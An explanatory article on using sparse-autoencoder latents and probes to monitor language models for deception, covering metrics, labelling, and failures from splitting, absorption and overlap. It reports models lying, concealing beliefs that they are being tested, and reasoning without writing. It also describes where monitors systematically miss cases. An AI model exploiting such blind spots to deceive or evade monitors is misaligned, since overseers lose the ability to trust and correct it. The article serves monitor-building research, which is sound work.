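# Feature splitting, absorption and overlap as obstacles to monitoring a language model's intentions

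## What a feature monitor reads

A feature monitor is a program that watches the numbers inside a language model as it runs and raises an alarm when they match a pattern that the monitor's builders link to a concept, such as deception. This makes it a white-box monitor, a safety tool that inspects a model's internals. Black-box monitors read only the model's answers and its chain of thought, which is the working that many current models write out before they answer. A feature monitor could in principle catch a plan that the model never writes down. Whether it does so in practice depends on how well the pattern represents the concept, which is the source of most of the difficulty.

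### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. Activations hold rich information about the model's computation, but as raw numbers they are opaque to humans (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Reading the numbers one at a time often doesn't help much, because a single position in the list (a neuron) can respond to several unrelated things.

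Most work on feature monitors therefore assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction: a fixed list of numbers, as long as the activation, which the model adds in when the concept is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

where h(x) is the activation on input x, each w is a direction and each ρ gives the strength of one property, such as "is written in French". To read a property off, one takes the dot product of the activation with a direction: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

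A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, and a model may well need to represent more than m concepts. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues note other explanations for some of the observations behind it.

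A model can store more features than it has dimensions because most concepts are absent from most tokens. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, one number h stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. The readout fails only when both are present, because h is then zero and both look absent. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so for features that appear on 1% of tokens, the readout fails on one token in ten thousand.

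Overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. The Welch bound implies that among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair has a dot product of absolute value at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). This minimum is 1/2 for three directions in a plane but only about 0.015 for forty thousand directions in four thousand dimensions, which is why large layers could plausibly hold so many concepts.

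### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody hands the researcher a list of a trained model's directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that estimates them from a large collection of activations, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on one of Anthropic's models, with the symbols slightly simplified:

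fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

ReLU replaces a negative number by zero. Each unit i has its own encoder weights eᵢ and bias bᵢ, and dᵢ is the vector that the unit adds to the rebuilt activation x̂ when it fires; c is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to lower the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to how strongly each unit fires, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the vector, training could reduce the penalty without changing the copy by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes the standard form, which avoids this problem by fixing the length of the decoder vectors and penalising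 only the coefficients. Other designs control sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest coefficients on each token, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each unit.

Each unit of the SAE is a latent, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and their number is its width. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. A feature is a property that the language model itself represents, and a latent may or may not match one. Much of the literature, including the 2024 report by Templeton and colleagues, uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that the match needs evidence. The training objective doesn't supply that evidence, because it rewards reconstruction and sparsity rather than the recovery of any particular structure, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability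 in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

A toy case small enough to work by hand shows the encoder in action. Suppose that a layer has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with decoder directions 120° apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0), for "written in French"
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), for "deceptive"
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), for "about cooking"

In this example, the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, and the biases and offset are zero. The deception direction is d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), where 0.87 stands for √3/2. A deceptive English text that is not about cooking, with deception at strength 2, gives the activation x = 2d₂ = (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the deception latent fires, at 2, and the decoder reconstructs x exactly.

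A text that is French at strength 2 and deceptive at strength 1 has activation 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only the French latent fires. The deception latent is exactly zero, even though the text is deceptive, because the French part of the activation cancels the deceptive part in its dot product. The rebuilt activation is (1.5, 0), the squared error is 0.75, and with λ = 0.1 the total loss is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90.

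The activation still contains the deception, though. The only way to build (1.5, 0.87) from at most two of these directions, with positive coefficients, is to take 2 of the first and 1 of the second. That code would have a loss of just 0.3, but this encoder can't produce it, because it takes one dot product per latent and sets negative results to zero. Overlaps in a real layer are usually far smaller than 1/2, so one concept would rarely hide another so completely. Even so, Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies, warn against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

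### From a latent to an alarm

The simplest feature monitor reads one latent and fires whenever its activation fᵢ(x) exceeds a threshold t. If a single firing triggers an action, such as halting the model or sending the conversation to a human reviewer, the monitor is a tripwire.

The main alternative to a latent is a linear probe. The builder takes labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive replies, and fits a weight vector w and a bias b so that w · x + b is high for the deceptive ones. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need labels or a concept named in advance, so it can turn up candidate concepts that nobody thought to look for. Companies already build monitors from probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes that detect reward hacking, which is earning a high score by cheating at the task. With either kind of detector, a good detection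 score doesn't show that the model is using the concept, let alone that it intends anything, because a property can be readable from the activations without affecting what the model does next.

Four numbers measure how well a monitor detects deception. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are deceptive and the monitor flags 60 replies, 40 of them deceptive.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
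| Precision | share of alarms that are correct | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| Recall | share of true cases on which the monitor fires | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False alarm rate | share of harmless cases on which it fires | 20/950 = 0.02 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. For a tripwire, the ten deceptive replies that raised no alarm are the main concern, and they are also the hardest to measure. False alarms can be counted by reviewing the alarms, but finding the misses requires known cases of deception from a source other than the monitor.

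### The latents of 2024

Much of the hope that an SAE could supply such a monitor comes from a May 2024 report by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. Earlier work had mostly used small models, and it was unclear whether the method would scale. The team trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

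Some of the live latents seemed to represent things a safety team would want to watch for: influence and manipulation, secrecy, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and coups and treacherous turns. (In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when a system that has behaved well while weak turns on its overseers.) The team also clamped latents, holding them at chosen values while the model ran, to test whether they affected its behaviour. With the secrecy latent clamped at five times its observed maximum, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

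The closest thing to a deception monitor was a small case study. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a model of this kind cannot. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that reply. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

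Templeton and colleagues were more careful about this than many of their readers. They distinguished knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and wrote that their work did not show that any of these latents were useful for safety. The texts they printed for the treacherous-turn latent support this caution. One is about a company's bait-and-switch after an acquisition, and another is about a prosecutor who need not keep a promise. The latent clearly responds to betrayal as a topic, but these examples don't show whether it would fire when a model plans a betrayal of its own. The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations in the format that the deployed model used.

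There was also no detection score. The team checked precision for four latents with simple subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, by having another model grade about 1,000 activations of each. Strong activations nearly always fitted the label, while weak ones fitted it less well. The team found it harder to measure recall, or how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, and thought their dictionaries probably contained orders of magnitude fewer features than the model. It seems right to class the safety latents, as Shi and colleagues do, as a demonstration that SAEs can find candidates whose performance on a monitoring task has yet to be measured.

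### The case for internals in 2026

Since then the large interpretability teams have become more practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar turn. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) lists monitoring misalignment that models don't verbalise among its main directions.

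Black-box monitoring may be getting weaker. Lindsey argues that as models improve, more of their reasoning takes place internally and never appears in the text. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what their written reasoning looks like. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow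 more intelligent.

There is some evidence that activations can sometimes reveal beliefs that a model doesn't state. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different tool, which translates activations into ordinary sentences, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported the finding. A monitor built from SAE latents has to detect such beliefs reliably, and four problems make this difficult. Splitting divides one concept among several narrower latents, so a monitor using only one of them covers only part of the concept. Absorption stops a general latent from firing on some true cases because a more specific latent carries its direction there. Overlap between concepts lets a latent fire on things that merely tend to accompany the target, such as fiction about liars. Retraining the SAE from another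 random start can produce different latents, so the one that a monitor relies on may have no counterpart in the next dictionary.

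## Deciding what the monitor must catch and how to score it

A latent can have gaps only relative to a target, so a builder has to choose the target before testing for gaps. "Deception" is too loose a target because it covers at least four things a monitor might detect, and each needs different labels.

| Target | Example | What a labeller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text about deception | A summary of *Othello* | The text |
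| Harmful request | A user asks for a phishing email and the model refuses | The request and a policy on harm |
| Deceptive act | An agent reports that its tests passed although the log shows failures | The output, the facts, and evidence that the model knew them |
| Intention to deceive | The agent writes that report so that the user will approve the code | The model's beliefs and goals, and how its output depends on them |

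The four often occur separately. A model that summarizes *Othello* writes about lies without deceiving anyone. The evidence for the treacherous-turn latent in Claude 3 Sonnet likewise links it only to the topic of treacherous turns.

### Labels for acts and for intentions

To label an act as deceptive or not, someone has to compare the model's output with the facts, which a game can supply. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes five settings in which deception is advantageous but the model is not prompted to deceive. A move in a bluffing game counts as deceptive when the player's claim does not match the cards, and a recommendation in an advice task does when it is off the shortest path.

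Even exact labels don't guarantee that a monitor learns the intended target. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent pressed another for a secret that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. An exact text match identified the outputs that leaked the secret, so labelling them required no judge. A probe trained on these labels caught most leaks before the agent wrote them, but it also fired on disclosures that the operator permitted, so it had mostly learned to detect upcoming disclosures, whether or not they broke the rule.

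Outside such settings, the labeller also has to show that the model knew its statement was false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) target only knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief: the conversation contains clear proof, such as a tool result; the model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is gone; or its training required it to learn the fact. When the proof is in the conversation, the label is the same for every model, which helped them assemble 163,016 labelled transcripts. A model's denial that it has a hidden goal is much harder to label, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and true from another.

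Knowing falsehoods are a narrower target than deception, and Hollinsworth and colleagues don't aim to detect intent. True statements can also deceive if the speaker selects them to create a false impression, as the labelling rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) notes. It is also unclear whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it denies that the Earth is round. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts such a denial as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, and because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. A builder could reasonably decide otherwise, which would change the labels.

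Intention is the hardest target because nobody can observe it directly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In the paper's account, knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer infer the third. An observer can reasonably guess that an animal is driven by hunger or fear, but a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain, and a prompt can change its beliefs. When the researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it held to that identity so firmly that they thought the prompt had changed its belief. If so, its false answers about itself were honest. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach. It lied to the president,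 but also narrated its own posture and gaze, as if writing fiction.

A misleading output isn't enough to show that a model intends to mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, though nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone. For a language model, Shkolnikov proposes comparing the lie of denying a trade that happened, which protects the gains, with the lie of admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If the model favours only the profitable lie, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to its choice. Even then, the strategy may have come from the prompt or the training data.

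A comparison like this takes more than one run of the model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) argues more generally that, for several central alignment properties, no single transcript can show a violation or rule one out.

A model's intention is easy to label when the model writes it down. But Smith and colleagues warn that labels taken from the chain of thought count every unwritten deception as benign, so a detector that scores well on them may only recognise the language of scheming. Such a detector could miss unwritten deception, which is the main reason to build a feature monitor.

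Even a reliable detector of deceptive intent would miss some dangerous behaviour. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two equally hostile models, one that hides its hostility and one that rationalises it. When each model processed its own generated reasoning, a probe always flagged the first and never flagged the second. For now, a builder can defend a claim to detect particular acts, but most available labels can't support a claim to detect intentions.

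### Whether a score tracks the request or the model

Harmful requests are easier to label, and harm scores can be compared with the model's behaviour, since models refuse some of these requests and answer others. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) uses this to examine what harm scores track.

Mishra and colleagues mainly studied Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025. It computes one average activation from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and another from 100 harmless requests that it answered. A new prompt gets a high score if its activation is closer to the harmful average. Zhao and colleagues had reported that models encode harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and their decision to refuse at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text just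 before the reply. Mishra and colleagues took readings at both positions in 15 open models. They tested 38 readers, each a combination of scoring method, position and training set.

They write a model's score on prompt x as

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + noise

where J is a judgment of how harmful the request is and P is the model's plan, which rises with its probability of refusing. If P dominates, the monitor is a poor check on the model, because any wording that talks the model out of refusing lowers the score as well. Ordinary accuracy can't separate J from P, since models mostly refuse what is harmful and answer what is not.

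The tests rely on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect ranking.

To hold harm fixed, the team computed a within-class AUROC. Among harmful prompts only, it measures how often a prompt that the model refused scores higher than one it answered; they did the same among harmless prompts. A value above 0.5 means that the score follows the model's refusals even when harm is the same. These are the medians over the 15 models:

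| Score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Latent Guard, template token | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Latent Guard's score of 0.71 at the instruction token may partly reflect the wording of the prompts rather than anything about the model. The control is a text-only classifier trained on the same 200 prompts without access to the model. It uses TF-IDF, which weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are. It still scored above 0.5, because the prompts that look most harmful are also the ones that models in general refuse.

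The team therefore compared only prompts that the same share of the other models had refused. At the instruction token, the values became 0.59 for harmful prompts and 0.62 for harmless ones, and the values for most individual models were no longer clearly above chance. At the template token, they stayed at 0.76 and 0.80.

A further test used prompts on which two models, A and B, behaved differently. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's score for A's own refusals on those prompts, and π_BA the same for B. The statistic is

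Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Π is zero if both scores are the same function of the text, because B answered every prompt that A refused. The median Π was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. For comparison, the model's probability of opening with a refusal phrase reached 0.45. The instruction-token score therefore mostly reflects the prompt, while the template-token score mostly reflects the model's decision.

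The prompt-based score turned out to be the weaker detector. On test prompts like those in training, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, which is useless for choosing between them. The team therefore used 2,248 reworded prompts, including harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments or jailbreaks and harmless requests with alarming words. A refusal also works as a detector here: the median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and, as false alarms, 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each monitor, the team set the threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. At that matched false alarm rate, the median catches were:

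| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 22.5% |
| Text-only classifier, 2,000 examples per class | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, instruction token, 2,000 examples per class | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, template token | 43.9% |

Latent Guard outperformed the model's own refusals at detecting harmful prompts only at the token position where it tracks those refusals. Part of that gain comes from labelling refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals worded differently. Training on more harm labels also made the template-token probe worse. It beat the refusals by 8.2 percentage points with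 100 examples per class but trailed them by 2.5 points with 2,000.

A harmless prompt asking for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay shows how the two token positions differ. Llama-3-8B answered the prompt, but Latent Guard flagged it at the instruction token only, a false alarm over the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused the prompt, and Latent Guard made the same mistake by flagging it at the template token only.

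In one exception, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class beat the refusal by roughly 50 points when the threshold was set on alarming but harmless prompts alone. At that threshold, though, the linear probe at the instruction token flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers. Each threshold depends on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, and the 38 readers include no SAE latents and none that pool over many tokens, so these results don't show that activations can't supply an independent check on a model. But the same controls apply to any deception latent, and a builder who skips them can't tell whether the latent adds anything to a word count or to the model's visible behaviour.

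### Rare cases and false alarms

AUROC averages a monitor's performance over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for agents that obey instructions planted in their tools' output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 successful attacks.

When true cases are rare, even a good threshold produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor covers one million conversations, 100 of which contain a deceptive act, with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

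- true alarms: 0.80 × 100 = 80
- false alarms: 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

About 80 of 1,080 alarms are real, a precision of 7.4%. That may be fine for a review team, which would read 13 or 14 flagged conversations for each deceptive one it found. A tripwire that halts the model would interrupt about 1,000 harmless conversations to stop 80 deceptive ones, and would still miss 20. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%.

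The unit over which a false-alarm rate is measured matters as much as the rate itself. If a monitor has n independent chances to fire on a harmless conversation, each with probability p, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and ten chances, this is about 1%, so the thousand false alarms become ten thousand. Raghav's probe had this problem in practice. At a threshold that flagged 5% of benign calls to the model, it caught 82% of the leaking calls, but only 24% of flagged calls were real leaks. Halting on any alarm would have stopped most benign episodes.

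Verifying a very low false alarm rate also requires many harmless cases. A formula that Gao uses requires at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a threshold for a 5% rate with 95% confidence, and 2,995 for a 0.1% rate. These cases must resemble the traffic on which the monitor will be used.

### Random and systematic misses

Repeated chances to fire increase false alarms, but they can also make a mediocre detector effective. Suppose a deceptive episode has ten relevant tokens and the monitor misses each one independently with probability 0.3. It misses the whole episode with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

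A monitor might instead catch every deceptive token except those of one subtype, such as lies by omission. If that subtype makes up 5% of cases, the monitor misses 5% of episodes, however long they run. Its recall per token is 95%, against 70% for the monitor with random misses, yet it misses more than 8,000 times as many episodes. Absorption can produce this pattern because it can consistently keep a latent from firing on one kind of case.

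An average score hides such a gap because it mostly reflects the common cases. If a monitor ranks 95% of deceptive cases above every harmless one and can't tell the other 5% from harmless text, its AUROC is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that overall scores can obscure performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

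Overall recall can hide a monitor's failure on a rare kind of lie. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that a probe almost perfectly separated honest replies from lies that the prompt had asked for. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it flagged only 2% of the lies that nobody had asked for. Those made up 122 of 2,928 deceptive responses, so missing nearly all of them lowered overall recall by only about four points. The team cautions that these lies are subtle, and some may not be lies at all. In one missed response, the model tells a religious leader that explosives passed through its checkpoint undetected, the main fact it could have hidden.

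A monitor may also miss the cases that matter most, the harmful requests that the model answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at several levels of bluntness. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. On the indirect versions, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught 67% of the requests that the model refused and only 21% of those it answered. Adding a second monitor helped little, because 15 of the 21 pairs tested missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

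Reporting recall separately for each subtype exposes such gaps if the test set is large enough. Among 50 deceptive replies, only two or three would belong to a subtype with a 5% share, too few to distinguish a recall of 0% from one of 50%. The breakdown also covers only the subtypes someone thought to label. A subtype's share could grow considerably if a user discovers the gap or if training penalises only the lies the monitor flags.

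## Finding every latent that carries the concept

Once the builder has a target and labelled cases, they can look for latents to watch. One latent is often not enough because of feature splitting, in which a concept is divided among several narrower latents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first described feature splitting, using SAEs of several widths trained on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, and that latent seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

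Together, the three latents seemed to cover everything the single latent had. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to a token that decodes to six spaces. This led them to conclude that it fires on base64 that encodes readable text. They had studied one of the three in detail before asking why it missed some base64 strings.

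A person reading the dictionary loses little from such a split. Related latents have similar decoder directions, so they form a cluster, and the finer division can be informative. Here it showed that the model distinguishes between kinds of base64.

A monitor that reads only one latent can miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models a split with a parent latent that has activation z and decoder direction d. In another dictionary, several children with the same direction replace it. On each input, one child has activation z and the others have zero, so their contributions always add up to zd and the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. But if the parent caught 90% of deceptive replies and one child covers a third of those, a monitor on that child catches only 30% of deceptive replies.

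How much this matters depends on where the split falls. A long base64 string contains both letters and digits, so a monitor on either latent would still catch most strings. If one latent covered lies about money and another covered lies about test results, a monitor on the first would miss any conversation that contained only the second kind of lie, however long it ran. There may also be no general latent to monitor instead. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

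A better dictionary wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the model itself may not represent the concept as one feature. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, suggests that "is the letter L" might be "is a capital L or a lower-case l". "Deception" is a much looser category, so it could plausibly correspond to many features. The builder therefore needs to find all the latents that carry the concept.

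### Searching by label

The quickest way to find candidate latents is to search a catalogue of automatic labels. A language model writes each label by reading texts on which the latent fires and briefly describing what they have in common.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried this for deception. They adapted a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and wins more easily by denying it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In a Gemma model, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire during most of the lies, and only a latent for secrecy fired reliably. They call their results preliminary, give no firing rates for these latents, and ran some models only a few times. Still, the result is what one would expect if the labels describe text about deception.

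The problem isn't specific to deception. *AxBench* (2025) took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of latents and generated texts with and without each concept. It then tested two ways of choosing a latent as the detector, on two models at two layers each:

| How the latent was chosen | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 |
| The latent that best separated labelled training texts | 0.917 |

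So even a latent was often a poor detector of what its own label described. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 on the same texts, so the higher score is less impressive than it looks, but the gap between the two rows is large.

One reason for the gap is that labels tend to be too broad. If a latent fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the label will probably be just "Tom". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this example and reports an informal check in which language models turned labels into exact text patterns. About half of the latents matched their patterns almost perfectly, and the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent whose public label was about web development. Texts written to fit that label never activated the latent, which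 responded to a single programming language, Dart.

The usual score for a latent's label is poor at detecting when the latent misses part of a concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes SAEBench's version, in which a language model sees the label and 14 short windows of text, and guesses which ones the latent fired on. Four of the windows are taken from text where it fired, and the other ten are chosen at random. If one window in a thousand contains deception, the chance that any of the ten random windows does is only about 1%. A label can therefore get a perfect score even if its latent misses half of all deceptive text.

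Even when two latents are both labelled accurately, a reader can miss that one covers a gap in the other. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that shows similar latents side by side. An expert using it found one latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. The label for the "state" latent was correct, but it would not have led a reader to the other latent.

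### How reliably a latent fires on new text

Label scores start from texts on which the latent fired. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) instead measures feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that already activate it.

For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. They left out labels because a vague label would produce unsuitable passages and make the latent's score misleadingly low.

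They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the passages were fair tests, annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate their latent with the original examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these passages as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

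About 6% of well-labelled latents therefore had serious gaps, which is fairly reassuring, but the figure probably doesn't apply to a deception monitor. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that needed more context than a short passage provides. That removed 79% of the latents they sampled from the dictionaries of this width. A latent that fires when an agent lies about a log file it read 50 pages earlier could easily be excluded on both grounds.

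High sensitivity doesn't rule out splitting either. A latent that fires on every false claim in a political speech, and on nothing else, has a sensitivity of 1 because all the new passages will contain such claims. Its recall for deception in general could still be very low. Sensitivity measures gaps within what a latent already covers, so the builder has to look elsewhere for the rest of the concept.

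### Searching by example and by direction

Reading the examples that activate a latent most strongly corrects some bad labels, but those examples aren't typical. Kim and colleagues instead sample from four bands of activation strength. All such examples come from the text collection, so if it contains no conversations in which a model deceives a user, no latent's examples will include one.

A builder with labelled cases can run them through the SAE and rank latents by how well they separate cases with the concept from cases without it, as *AxBench* did for its higher score. This ranking picks up any difference between the two groups. When DeLeeuw and colleagues compared prompts on which a model agreed to insider trading with prompts on which it refused, the top latents included ones for securities regulation and for code that executes trades. These may reflect the wording of the prompts more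 than the model's decision.

A narrow latent can also rank highest for a broad concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which studies images, the single latent that best matched "sports ball" in one dictionary had four top images, all related to tennis.

Another approach is to train a linear probe on the activations and look for latents that point the same way, as measured by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained 26 probes on Gemma-2-2B, one for each letter a word can start with, and compared them with the encoder weights of every latent. For each letter, one latent or at most a couple were clearly more similar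 to the probe than the rest.

Cosine similarity ignores how strongly a latent fires. A latent's contribution along the probe's direction is its activation times the overlap between its decoder direction and the probe. A latent with an overlap of 0.1 that fires at 10 therefore contributes as much as one with an overlap of 0.5 that fires at 2, but a search by cosine would probably miss the first. The search also inherits the probe's flaws. If the probe has learned to detect upcoming disclosures instead of forbidden ones, the latents nearest to it will probably do the same.

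### Counting splits with a k-sparse probe

These searches rank latents one at a time. A k-sparse probe tests how well k latents work together. Chanin and colleagues build one in three steps:

1. Train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
2. Keep the k latents with the largest weights.
3. Train a new classifier on those k alone.

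They then raise k by one and compare the F1 scores. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count the added latent as part of a split:

F1(k + 1) − F1(k) > 0.03

Their main example comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on the first layer of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on those that start with a capital "L". A probe for "starts with L" does markedly better with two latents than with one. For the letter N, adding latents barely improves the probe, so the test detects no split. Chanin and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at cases like these, where real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. They don't think this kind of split is necessarily a problem, since both halves are easy to find.

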